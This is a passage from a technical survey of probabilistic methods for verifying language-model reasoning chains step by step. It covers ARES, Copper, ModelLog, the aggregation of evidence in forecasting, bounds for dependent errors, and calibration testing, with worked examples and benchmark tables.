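Mukherjee and colleagues also planted errors in correct chains and adjusted the later steps to match. With the three-stage method, GPT-4o correctly labelled 87% of the steps in these chains, but only 65% in chains where a model had made the mistakes itself. Planted errors therefore make a checker look better than it is. The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview. The researchers inspected 71 of its error labels and found problems with five.

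### Sampling the accepted premises

The three-stage method gives each step a firm verdict, so one mistaken verdict can condemn or clear everything that depends on it. You and colleagues avoid this with ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), which accepts each step only with a certain probability. It starts from base claims, such as the facts in the question, each with a given probability of being sound. It then goes through the chain many times. Each run works like this:

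1. Include each base claim with its given probability.
2. Take the next step in the chain, and have the entailment model estimate the probability that the included claims entail it. Record this number.
3. Add the step to the included claims with that same probability. Otherwise, leave it out for the rest of the run.
4. Repeat the second and third stages until the chain ends.

A step's score is the average of the numbers recorded for it. When a step depends on a doubtful claim, some of the runs omit that claim, which lowers the step's score.

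In symbols, let αᵢ be 1 if a run includes claim i and 0 if it does not. If base claim i has probability pᵢ, the probability of a particular selection of the n base claims is the product, over all of them, of

pᵢ^αᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − αᵢ).

(The published formula has αᵢ as both exponents, which must be a misprint, since any claim left out would then contribute a factor of 1.) For each later step, one multiplies by the entailment probability if the run includes the step, and by 1 minus that probability if it does not. The score of the k-th step is then

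τₖ = Σ Pr(α) · E(C(α), Cₙ₊ₖ),

where the sum covers every possible selection α of the earlier claims, C(α) is the set of claims in that selection, and E is the entailment model. The number of selections doubles with every claim, so ARES estimates the sum by sampling.

In the museum example, suppose we add to the question that Ana had just come back from a weekend away. This makes it likely, but not certain, that the 3rd was a Monday, so the first step scores 0.8. The entailment model gives the second step 0.9 if the first was accepted in the run and 0.1 if it wasn't. The third step scores 0.9 if the second was accepted and 0.05 if it wasn't.

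| Step | ARES score | Score against all earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| The 3rd was a Monday | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The museum was closed on the 3rd | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Ana did not visit it on the 3rd | 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.05 = 0.68 | 0.90 |

If the question contained no hint about the weekday and the first step scored 0, ARES would score the other two steps 0.10 and 0.14. Their scores against all earlier text would still be 0.90.

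Sampling whole selections also correctly handles steps that share a premise. Suppose two steps each follow with certainty from the claim that the 3rd was a Monday, which scores 0.8, and a third step needs both. Multiplying the two steps' scores as if they were independent would give the third step 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. ARES always includes or excludes the two steps together, so the third scores 0.8.

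Scores still tend to fall along a chain. If the museum chain continued with the same probabilities as in its last row, the eighth step would score 0.49, although the entailment model rated each inference at 0.9. The drop reasonably reflects accumulated doubt, but a fixed threshold of 0.5 would flag the step even though nothing is particularly wrong with it. You et al. instead use labelled chains to choose the threshold.

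They also prove that, with enough runs, all the estimated scores are close to the exact ones with high probability, and that the number of runs needed grows only logarithmically with the chain's length. The "guarantees" in their title cover only this sampling error. If the entailment model wrongly accepts a step, more runs won't correct the mistake.

In the main tests of ARES, the entailment model was a general language model with a prompt. It assigned one of seven labels from "very likely" to "very unlikely", which ARES converted to 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The middle label, "neutral", is a problem for finding gaps because if the model assigns it to a step unrelated to the premises, ARES accepts the step in half of its runs.

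### How well ARES finds faulty steps

You et al. compared ARES with several other methods on four datasets. One of these methods used the same entailment model to judge each step against all earlier text. Another had a language model read the whole chain and grade every step at once. The table gives macro-F1, which weights sound and unsound steps equally.

| Dataset | Language model | ARES | All earlier text | Model judge |
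|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimTrees | GPT-4o-mini | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.628 |
| ClaimTrees | Qwen3-4B | 0.723 | 0.480 | 0.502 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | GPT-4o-mini | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.530 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | Qwen3-4B | 0.517 | 0.384 | 0.366 |
| PRMBench | GPT-4o-mini | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.643 |
| PRMBench | Qwen3-4B | 0.636 | 0.641 | 0.675 |
| DeltaBench | GPT-4o-mini | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.381 |
| DeltaBench | Qwen3-4B | 0.498 | 0.506 | 0.494 |

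The large gains are on ClaimTrees, which the researchers built to contain carried-forward errors. Its chains apply rules about meaningless symbols, such as "if I have AZ, I can derive DG". The researchers removed one rule from the premises but left the step that uses it, so that step and all later ones are unsound. In one example, the chain uses the missing rule to derive SG, then uses a rule from the premises to derive C6 from SG. ARES scored both steps 0. The entailment model, when given all earlier text, scored the first step 0 and the second 1.

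ARES's advantage grew as chains got longer. From 5 steps to 50, the model judge's F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.39, while ARES's rose from 0.87 to 0.89. You et al. also inserted faulty steps that no later step relied on. All three methods scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on these chains, so ARES's gain on ClaimTrees comes from handling errors that spread to later steps.

CaptainCookRecipes applies the same idea to cooking. In one omelette recipe, the researchers removed the cilantro from the list of ingredients, so the rules no longer allowed chopping it, adding it to the bowl or beating the mixture. Given all the earlier text, the entailment model accepted the later step of cooking the tomatoes and every step after it. ARES scored these steps between 0 and 0.21.

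PRMBench contains mathematical solutions and versions of them altered to include errors, while DeltaBench contains long chains from reasoning models. On these more natural chains, ARES has little or no advantage over the simpler use of the same entailment model. Weiqiu You and colleagues suggest that errors spread less in such chains, and that the labels don't always mark the errors that do spread. The model judge did badly on DeltaBench with GPT-4o-mini, partly because it sometimes returned the wrong number of scores.

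With Qwen3-4B, ARES scored lower than the model judge on PRMBench. On DeltaBench, simply comparing each step with the base claims scored 0.579, higher than ARES. Qwen3-4B tends to accept any next step, and if an entailment model accepts an unsound step, ARES will too. Both models are small by current standards, and a stronger one might improve the results of any of these methods.

In another test, the methods had to choose between the original and the altered version of a PRMBench solution.

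| Method | Right choice, by average score of all steps | Right choice, by score of the last step |
|---|---|---|
| ARES | 73% | 66% |
| All earlier text | 79% | 24% |
| Model judge | 57% | 25% |

Averaging favours the simpler method, although the 6-point difference is small compared with standard errors of more than 4 points. A planted error lowers at least one step's score, and therefore the average, even if the later steps look fine. The last step's score reflects the error only if the method has carried it forward. Guessing would be right half the time, so the 24% and 25% probably mean that these methods often gave both last steps the same score and ties counted as failures.

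### Errors that show only later

ARES scores each step using only what comes before it, so later mistakes can't distort the score of an earlier step. You et al. list this among its merits. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) treats the same property as a weakness of checking step by step. A faulty step can look plausible until its consequences appear, and the checker then flags a later step instead of the one that introduced the error.

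For example, the guess that the 3rd was a Monday might score 0.8 and lead, several steps later, to the claim that the 14th was a Friday. If the question mentions a Saturday market on the 14th, ARES will give the later claim a low score but leave the guess at 0.8. Revising the probabilities to account for the contradiction would lower the probability of every claim that contributed to it, including the guess. A checker could therefore run ARES first and then revise the scores wherever it finds a contradiction.

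Another way to find the origin of an error is to map which steps depend on which. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) has GPT-5 pick out the smallest set of earlier steps that each step relies on, much as Mukherjee and colleagues do. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026) tests how reliable such maps are on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each break down into two to four smaller ones. Its method, Sampled BN, has a language model answer each smaller question several times for every combination of earlier answers that has come up. It then carries the resulting probabilities through the map to the final answer.

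With a correct map, this helped trace errors. When Llama-3.1-70B got a question wrong, the least certain intermediate answer was the original mistake 70% of the time. The final probabilities also ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better than voting among sampled chains did, though they were less well calibrated.

The method is sensitive to mistakes in the map. On 446 questions where Llama's own map was usable but not entirely correct, the answers had an F1 score (word overlap with the right answers) of 0.599, compared with 0.657 for the correct map. Even with a correct map, Sampled BN scored lower than voting on questions with four parts (0.499 compared with 0.577), probably because early mistakes became the starting point for later answers. ARES needs no map, since the entailment model receives all the accepted claims and has to identify the relevant ones.

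### A chain as a small probabilistic program

*CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs*, by Richardson, Feng and colleagues, represents the dependencies between steps as a program. In its language, Copper, each step is a variable that is true with a given probability, and "if" statements express which steps rely on which. One example asks whether the members of The Police could perform lawful arrests. The first step is that the members were musicians (0.86), and the second is that only law enforcement officers perform lawful arrests (0.96). If both hold, the program returns the conclusion "no" with a probability of 0.53. Otherwise it reports an error.

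Copper translates the program into a propositional formula and uses weighted model counting, as ProbLog does. The probability of "no" is 0.86 × 0.96 × 0.53 = 0.44, and the probability of an error is 0.56. If the user declares the second step certain, the probability of "no" rises to 0.46. Copper can also calculate how strongly the result depends on each number. In this example, the final inference has the largest effect, and raising its probability by 0.01 would raise the result by about 0.008.

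These numbers come from the language model's likelihoods, the probabilities it assigned to the text of each step given the preceding text. They don't measure whether a step is true or follows from anything. Richardson and colleagues prove that, with raw likelihoods, the result for a single chain is the probability that the model would write that chain. Using the confidences that the model stated in words (0.7, 0.9 and 0.8) gives 0.50 instead.

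Multiplying also penalises long chains. Ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60, while three steps at 0.85 give 0.61, so the chain with the weaker steps wins. In general, the chain with the better average log-likelihood per step loses if it is more than r times as long as the other, where r is the worse average divided by the better one. Here r is about 3.2, so nine steps at 0.95 would still have won.

In an example from Richardson and colleagues, a model generates reasoning about whether a sea kayak would fit into a normal car. The three steps for "no" have likelihoods of 0.839, 0.99 and 0.951, and the two steps for "yes" have 0.921 and 0.92. The average is slightly higher for "no", but the product is higher for "yes" (0.85, compared with 0.79 for "no"). Their sketch of the program would hide this problem, because it tests the path to "no" first and tries "yes" only if that path fails. Read literally,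 the sketch gives "yes" a probability of 0.18.

If each number were the true probability that its step is sound, and the steps were independent, the longer chain's lower score would be correct, since it has more chances to go wrong. But a chain can also be longer because it spells out more of the reasoning. Splitting one inference rated at 0.9 into three smaller ones rated at 0.95 each lowers the product to 0.86, even though it makes the argument easier to check. Ranking chains by their products therefore favors those that leave steps out.

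Copper's remedy is an operator called Factor, which combines step scores with any smooth function the user chooses. One such function, LogitPool, averages their log odds. It would give the ten-step chain 0.95 and the three-step chain 0.85, which removes the effect of length. But it can also hide a serious error. A chain with nine steps at 0.95 and one at 0.05 scores 0.91 under LogitPool, so it would rank above the three-step chain, even though the product of its step scores is 0.03.

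Richardson and colleagues use LogitPool in a second version of the kayak example. The model first outputs a confidence for each answer, 0.4 for "yes" and 0.7 for "no", and then writes three supporting steps for each. Copper uses the confidences as starting probabilities and the pooled scores as evidence. With the two confidences scaled to add up to 1, "no" ends up with a probability of about 0.67.

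They also propose measuring how far the numbers would have to change before the answer flipped. They report that the answers of programs like the second kayak example are harder to flip than those of programs that only multiply likelihoods, but they describe these case studies as ongoing and give no accuracy results. Copper is a precise way to state a scoring rule and find its flaws, but there is no evidence yet that it detects bad chains.

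### Adding up evidence instead of multiplying it

Forecasting provides more evidence about multiplication. Cheng, Richardson and Chin (2026), in *Analytica*, built a system that repeatedly breaks a prediction into smaller claims until an agent can investigate each one. For instance, "NVIDIA's revenue will beat expectations" might depend partly on whether spending on AI equipment is rising. An agent scores each of the smallest claims between 0 and 1, and the system combines the scores upwards to the original prediction.

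Cheng and colleagues compared three ways to combine the smaller claims into a score. The first has a language model read the reports on the smaller claims and give a score directly. The second has it write a logical formula, in which "A and B" becomes A × B and "A or B" becomes A + B − A × B. The third has it choose weights for a sum, such as 0.1 + 0.4A + 0.4B. They tested each on 736 events from prediction markets and financial markets, using three kinds of agent, with OpenAI's o3 as the language model. The table shows how often each version favoured the best option.

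| Agent | Agent alone | Direct score | Logical formula | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 53.9% | 63.2% | 57.6% | 65.6% |
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 63.0% | 69.2% | 66.3% | 71.1% |
| Data analysis in a notebook | 62.0% | 68.9% | 62.8% | 70.1% |

The weighted sum was best with every agent, beating the agent alone by an average of 9 percentage points (the 15.84% that Cheng and colleagues report is the relative improvement). The logical formula came last of the three each time. The weighted sum also varied least when Cheng and colleagues repeated the same forecasts, and it held up much better than the formula when they added random noise to the scores.

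They attribute this to how much of an error each rule passes on. In A × B, an error in A is multiplied by B, so if B is 0.9, 90% of the error reaches the result. In the weighted sum above, 40% of an error in A reaches the result, whatever B is.

But a weighted sum suits forecasts better than deductions. Rising spending on AI equipment is evidence for higher revenue, but the prediction could come true without it. In the museum chain, the closure follows only from the notice and the weekday together. If the notice is certain and the weekday certainly wrong, the weighted sum above still gives the closure 0.5, while the product gives 0. A chain checker should therefore multiply probabilities, or sample as ARES does, when a step needs all of its premises. It should use a weighted sum when several pieces of evidence each lend some support. Both rules assume that the smaller claims are independent.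 *Analytica* asks the model to choose independent claims, but Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always possible.

### Harmless omissions and real gaps

A low support score can mean either that nobody could justify the step or that the writer thought the justification too obvious to mention. For example, "The 3rd was a Monday, so Ana couldn't get in" leaves out the museum's notice and the fact that the museum was closed, but any reader who has the notice can supply both.

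In mathematics, leaving out a step can be harmless or a serious gap, depending on the step. *FATE* (2025), a benchmark of algebra problems, defines a gap as a key, non-trivial step that a proof leaves unproved. One of its problems is to prove that no group with 396 elements is "simple", i.e. that every such group contains a subgroup of a certain special kind. The model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 assumed the opposite, added up the elements of various subgroups and got at least 593. This contradicts the group's size only if no two of these subgroups share an element other than the identity, which the model didn't prove.

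The omission does no harm for the subgroups with 11 elements, because any algebraist knows that two different subgroups of the same prime size share only the identity. Different subgroups with 4 or 9 elements could share more, and showing that they don't is a difficult part of the problem. An entailment model that has learned how such proofs usually go could easily accept the omission in both cases.

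Instructions for model-based proof checkers now often include this distinction. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) tells its verifier to classify each issue it finds as a "critical error" or a "justification gap". A critical error breaks the argument, such as concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D. After finding one, the verifier stops checking the steps that depend on it but continues with independent parts, such as other cases of the proof. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) uses the same two categories and describes a justification gap as a step that may be correct but has an incomplete argument. This covers gaps from a skipped line of algebra to the missing proof about subgroups, so a checker still needs some way to judge how large a gap is.

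In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), human experts graded 435 proofs by language models on a scale from 0 to 7, with a separate marking scheme for each problem. Under one scheme, a proof loses one point if it doesn't use the fact that two roots are different, gets at most 5 points if its central lemma is flawed, and gets at most 3 if it stops after an early counting argument.

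They then compared the experts' grades with those of language models. Without a grading scheme or a sample solution, o3 graded 0.9 points too high on average, and its typical error was 1.7 points. With both, it no longer graded too high on average, and its typical error fell to 1.0 points. How much an omission matters depends on the problem, and a language model judges this better if someone has already identified the difficult parts.

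Most reasoning chains come without a marking scheme, but a checker can try to fill a gap and see what must be added. *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses complete chains with some steps removed to train a model, CoT-Bridge, to find where a chain skips steps and write the missing ones. VeriCoT's search for missing premises serves a similar purpose, but it has shown the danger that a "missing" premise may simply restate the step.

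The added steps therefore need checking too, for example by inserting them into the chain and running ARES again. If they score well and the doubtful step now does too, the omission was harmless. If an added step scores badly, the gap remains, but its location is now known more precisely. In the proof about 396 elements, the added claim that the subgroups share only the identity should score well for the subgroups with 11 elements and badly for the others.

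A checker can also measure whether the answer depends on the gap by scoring the last step twice, once with the doubtful step accepted in every run and once with it left out. The conclusion that Ana didn't visit scores 0.82 if ARES accepts the guess that the 3rd was a Monday and 0.14 if it doesn't, so the guess needs support before anyone relies on the answer. If the chain had also mentioned, without support, that Ana has a sister, leaving out that claim wouldn't change the score, and a reader could ignore the gap.

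## Setting the probabilities and checking their calibration

The museum examples used assumed probabilities, such as 0.8 for the guess that the 3rd was a Monday. A real checker needs a source for its probabilities, and the five common sources measure different things.

| Source | What the number measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How likely the model is to write these words next | A true claim scores low if the model would have phrased it differently |
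| Stated confidence | What the model writes when someone asks how sure it is | Models tend to repeat a few round numbers |
| Entailment model scores | How strongly one text supports another | A claim can follow from a false premise |
| Agreement across samples | How often the model reaches the same claim again | A model can repeat the same mistake |
| Weights learned from labelled chains | How often similar steps were right in the labelled set | New chains may differ from the labelled ones |

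*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts (2025)* predicts that the answers of a model trained only to predict text will agree with each other about as often as they are right, if the model can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone. A reasoning chain can violate this condition because the model may be unable to predict where the chain will lead until it has written it. Reinforcement learning can also break the match between agreement and accuracy, because it doesn't train the model to reproduce the distribution of its training text.

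When a model reasons before answering, agreement among its samples may still be a better measure of confidence than token probabilities. *The Cost of Reasoning (2026)* tested models that read images and text, with and without a reasoning chain. Reasoning made agreement better calibrated in all 16 comparisons and token probabilities worse calibrated in most of them. But agreement can also be high for wrong answers, so *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward (2026)* proposes training models to produce samples that agree mainly when they are right.

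*Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for scoring single steps. It samples several chains for a question, keeps those that end in the right answer, and scores each step by its similarity to the steps in those chains. In a shopping problem, correct chains may work out the cost of the pencils and the notebooks in either order, but all contain both costs. A step with a wrong operation matches none of them. This version requires the right answer, but a second version trains a model that can score new chains without it. Liu and colleagues point out that a correct but novel step can have a low token probability. Such a step can also get a low similarity score, because it resembles few of the others.

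### Why a token's probability is not the probability of a claim

A language model divides its probability among different wordings of the same claim. For example, it may put all its probability on the museum having been closed, but split it among "closed", "shut" and "not open". It also divides probability among different true claims. The small model SmolLM2-135M gives "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an", where thousands of other endings would also make a true sentence.

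Hofweber and colleagues explain that the first stage of training rewards a language model for matching its training text, whether or not the text is true, so a popular misconception can have a high probability. Later training may reward truthful answers, and they argue that representing the truth then becomes part of the function of the model's internal states. Even such training doesn't guarantee that claims with a probability of 0.8 are true 80% of the time.

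A checker can mostly avoid splitting probability among different wordings of the same claim by asking the model whether the claim is true and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". OrLog does something similar with "True" and "False". However, the result then depends on the question's phrasing.

### ModelLog's two corrections

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents ModelLog, a framework meant to correct for the competition between words. It treats each possible next word as a separate claim that the word is an acceptable continuation. Several words can be acceptable at once, so the probabilities of these claims don't have to sum to 1.

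ModelLog converts a token's probability p into log odds, adds an offset C, and converts the result back:

rescaled p = σ(ln(p/(1 − p)) + C),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The offset is the entropy of the most likely tokens, which make up, for example, 95% of the probability. This makes e^C roughly the number of serious alternatives. Suppose "closed" has a probability of 0.05. With 20 serious alternatives, its odds rise from 0.053 to 1.05, which gives a rescaled probability of 0.51. With only two, the rescaled probability is 0.10. A word therefore scores above one half if its share is larger than about the average for the serious alternatives. The rescaling uses no information about which completions are true, so "acceptable" still means acceptable to the model.

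ModelLog then uses weighted model counting to find the probability that a formula holds. Some formulas are easy to satisfy by chance, so it also calculates the probability of the formula when every basic claim has a probability of 0.5. "If A then B" holds in three of the four possible worlds, so its chance level is 0.75. If a model's raw score is 0.80, the corrected score is

(0.80 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = 0.2.

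The model has achieved only a fifth of the possible gain over chance. The same raw score would give a chance-adjusted score of 0.6 for "exactly one of A and B", which has a chance level of 0.5, and −0.6 for "if A and B, then C", which holds in seven of eight worlds and so has a chance level of 0.875.

Richardson and colleagues tested models from three families on short statements built from databases, such as "A golden retriever is a dog" and "A golden retriever is a mammal". The table shows the percentage of examples in which a model satisfied the formula better than chance. It includes the smallest and largest models of each family.

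| Model | If A then B | If A and B, then C | Exactly one of a claim and its negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 79.7 | 81.0 | 18.5 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 45.2 | 40.4 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 68.7 | 52.7 | 23.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 50.0 | 35.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 82.8 | 76.4 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 64.1 | 56.4 | 20.9 |

All of the models did badly on negation, and the larger ones satisfied the two "if" formulas less often. An example about *Ctenocephalides felis*, the cat flea, suggests why the larger models did worse on the "if" formulas. If "flea" is an acceptable description, "insect" should be too. The smallest Gemma model gives "flea" a rescaled probability of 0.07 and "insect" 0.78. The formula fails only if "flea" is acceptable and "insect" is not, which has a probability of 0.07 × 0.22, or 0.015. The corrected score is 0.94. The 12B model gives "flea" 0.83 and "insect"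 0.03, for a corrected score of about −2.2.

The small model does well here because it doesn't recognise the flea, and an implication with a false "if" part is true. The large model gives the more specific word a high probability and leaves little for the general one. When the test instead required all the true statements in an example to hold together, Gemma's decline on "if A then B" disappeared (39.5% for the smallest model and 40.7% for the largest). Llama's remained (60.8% for the smallest and 43.9% for the largest), so this effect can't be the whole explanation. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

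The results also depend on the offset. The largest Gemma model passed 24% of the tests on incompatible locations, such as Paris being in France and in Germany. This rose to 44% when the offset was the entropy of all tokens and to 59% when it was the logarithm of the number of likely tokens. Performance on the "if" formulas declined with model size under all three offsets. ModelLog scores are therefore useful for comparing models under one fixed rule, but a checker shouldn't use them as probabilities of truth without testing them against labelled claims.

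### When steps fail together

ModelLog treats separate claims as independent and multiplies their probabilities. This can cause large errors when the claims are steps in a chain. Suppose two steps each have a probability of 0.8 of being right. If they are never wrong together, at least one is wrong 40% of the time, so the probability that both are right is 0.6, compared with 0.8 if they are always wrong together. Multiplying gives 0.64, which is correct only if the errors are independent.

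The general limits are the Fréchet inequalities, which *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect (2022)* gives for any number of events:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − n + 1) ≤ P(all n are true) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

For ten steps at 0.9, the limits are 0 and 0.9.

Errors in a chain often occur together, because several steps may depend on the same misreading. The product is then too low. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report) (2018)* explains this with the rule

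P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Assuming that steps A and B are independent means replacing P(B | A) with P(B), which is too small if A makes B more likely. If the first step is right 80% of the time, and the second is right 95% of the time when the first is, the probability that both are right is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

The rule doesn't assume that steps are independent, so a checker can estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier steps are right, then multiply the estimates. The product is exact if the estimates are accurate. If the estimates already include the risk of earlier errors, multiplying them counts that risk again.

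### Ranges instead of single numbers

If nobody knows how the errors are related, a checker can report a range, such as 0.6 to 0.8 for the two steps. Nilsson's possible-worlds method also gave a range for the museum's closure. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models (2026)* applies the same principle to risk models. It fixes the probability of each separate event and searches all the joint probabilities consistent with those values.

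The inputs can be ranges too. *Towards Precision of Probabilistic Bounds Propagation (2013)* gives a rule for two linked steps when the first affects the conclusion only through the second. Suppose the probability that the 3rd was a Monday is between 0.7 and 0.9. The museum was closed with a probability of 0.85 to 0.95 if it was a Monday and 0.05 to 0.2 if it wasn't. The limits for the closure are then

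- lower: 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.61
- upper: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875

ARES gave the closure 0.74, near the middle of this range. With a threshold of 0.5, the checker can accept the step whatever the exact inputs are. If the threshold is 0.7, the verdict depends on inputs that nobody knows precisely, so the checker should leave the step undecided.

Ranges can become too wide to be useful, like the range of 0 to 0.9 for ten steps. Known independence narrows them, as *Constraint Propagation with Imprecise Conditional Probabilities (2013)* shows for chains of three linked claims. Data can also narrow them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II (2026)* uses records of how often the stages of a multi-stage AI agent succeed together. It finds the worst joint probability compatible with these records, after allowing for their limited number. A chain checker could do the same with labelled chains,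 for example by counting how often a translation error in one step is followed by an error in the next.

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, also get a range, by fine-tuning several versions of the same model with different settings and samples of the data. Each answer's range runs from the lowest to the highest probability that the versions give it. The system returns a single answer only if that answer's lower limit is above the upper limit of every other answer. If "closed" ranges from 0.55 to 0.8 and "open" from 0.2 to 0.45, it returns "closed". If one version had given "closed" 0.4 and "open" 0.6, the ranges would overlap and it would return both.

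On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to an answer 73–91% of the time and was right in 89–98% of those cases. When Manchingal and colleagues corrupted the accompanying text, the share of questions on which it committed fell from 87–92% to 65–71%. When they grouped answers by confidence, the ranges contained the actual accuracy in 24 of 30 groups. The ranges can miss the actual accuracy because they measure disagreement between versions. All the versions start from the same model, so they can make the same mistake.

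### Whether models' probabilities obey the rules

A checker that combines a model's probabilities assumes that they are consistent with each other. Models did poorly on an early test of this in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, where Freedman and Toni (2025) asked models from 2024 how likely various uncertain claims and their negations were. GPT-4o's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to a total more than 10 percentage points away from 100% in 59% of pairs. GPT-4o also gave a more specific version of a claim a lower probability than the original only 66% of the time, though this figure somewhat understates its consistency because Freedman and Toni counted equal probabilities as failures.

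More recent models do better on some rules. In *OptimismBench (2026)*, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never gave "A and B" a higher probability than A in the English tests. But when tested on how a probability should change with the size of a cause, all five models in the comparison got the direction wrong 28–33% of the time. That rule depends on knowledge of the world as well as probability theory, so a model could break it without contradicting itself.

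How a checker obtains the probabilities also matters. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared two methods on the open model Qwen3.8-27B: using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the answer, and asking the model to write down probabilities. They also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Each of the 160 items had exactly one correct label out of three, such as "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". The questions included whether a label applied and whether it did *not* apply.

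| Method | Average distance of the two probabilities from a total of 1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 of 480 pairs | 1 of 480 pairs |
| Qwen, stated probabilities | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |

The same Qwen model leaned towards "yes" with one method and towards "no" with the other. Its stated probabilities were also coarse, and 70% of them were either 0.05 or 0.95.

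The first-token results for entailment are a particular problem for step checkers. On average, Qwen gave "the label is entailment" a probability of 0.11 and "the label is not entailment" 0.42. A checker would therefore give entailment an average probability of 0.11 if it used the first question, but 0.58 if it used the second and subtracted that probability from 1. Asking the model to choose among the three labels guarantees that the probabilities add up to 1, but they can still depend on the question format. Jev's probabilities for the same label differed by an average of 0.09 between the yes-or-no and multiple-choice versions.

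Probabilities can also be useless even if they obey these rules. Li and colleagues note that a model that gave every label a probability of 1/3 and its negation 2/3 would pass all of their tests.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a rule that is closer to what a chain checker does. In one item, news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The probability of closure should be the same whether a model estimates it directly or considers separately the cases in which one of the sources is careful or careless. The correct values are 0.258 for "careful", 0.114 for closure if the source is careful, and 0.374 if it is careless:

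0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation and measured the gap between the direct answer and the calculated one in log odds. The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than 2 percentage points for both. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both had average gaps of 0.26. When Potash reworded the questions, GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several answers would reduce them, but many of Gemini's gaps remained.

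The gaps were largest when the claim combined several linked parts and the evidence was described in words like "usually". These items resemble a reasoning chain more than the others do. GPT-6.1 Sol had an average gap of 0.16 on them, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had 0.80. A gap of 0.80 could mean a probability of 0.50 by one route and 0.69 by the other.

In every model, direct answers that differed from the calculated answer by more than 0.5 had two to five times the error of those that differed by at most 0.1. Part of this is arithmetic, since two different answers can't both be right. But the calculated answer was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39–49% of cases, depending on the model. A checker can treat a large gap between the two answers as a reason to distrust a step, but it shouldn't assume that splitting a claim into parts gives a more accurate probability.

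### Testing a finished score

To test whether a score works as a probability, a researcher needs chains in which people have marked the steps as right or wrong. Suppose a checker gives 100 labelled steps these scores:

| Score | Steps | Right steps | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |

A reliability curve plots the share of correct steps against the checker's score. For a calibrated checker, the points lie on the diagonal. Here, the two higher scores are each 0.1 too high. The expected calibration error averages the distances from the diagonal, weighted by the share of steps at each score, which gives 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.09.

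The Brier score is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one. It is 0.196 in this example, and lower is better. A checker that gave every step 0.65, the overall share of right steps, would have a calibration error of 0 but a worse Brier score of 0.228. *Know What You Don't Know (2025)* warns that measures based on groups can reward this kind of uninformative score. Reporting the Brier score alongside the calibration error exposes the problem.

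A single calibration curve for all steps can hide differences between early and late steps. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability (2026)*, the calibration error more than doubled between the first step and the eighth, although few chains were long enough to be included in the later figures. Researchers should therefore draw separate curves for early and late steps if they have enough data.

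If the scores rank the steps well but are wrong as probabilities, a simple correction may be enough. Platt scaling replaces a score s with σ(as + b) and chooses a and b to fit labelled steps. *EviGen (2026)*, a system that writes and checks explanations of clinical predictions, used it to reduce the calibration error of its step scores from 0.780 to 0.028. Many of the wrong steps in this test were deliberate corruptions, such as a reversed sign, and natural mistakes may be harder to score.

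The threshold for flagging a step depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a faulty step is four times as bad as flagging a sound one, a calibrated checker should flag every step whose probability of being sound is below 0.8. At 0.8, not flagging and flagging have the same expected loss (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). If the score is uncalibrated, researchers have to find the best threshold by trying different values on labelled chains.

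The result needs to be measured on different chains from the ones used to set the probabilities and the threshold. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias (2026)* does this for a group of model judges. It fits the weights and settings on 500 questions, fixes them, and evaluates the judges on another 500. For reasoning chains, all the chains for one question should go into the same half. Otherwise, the same mistake may appear in both halves, which makes the threshold look better than it is.

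### Moving to a new domain

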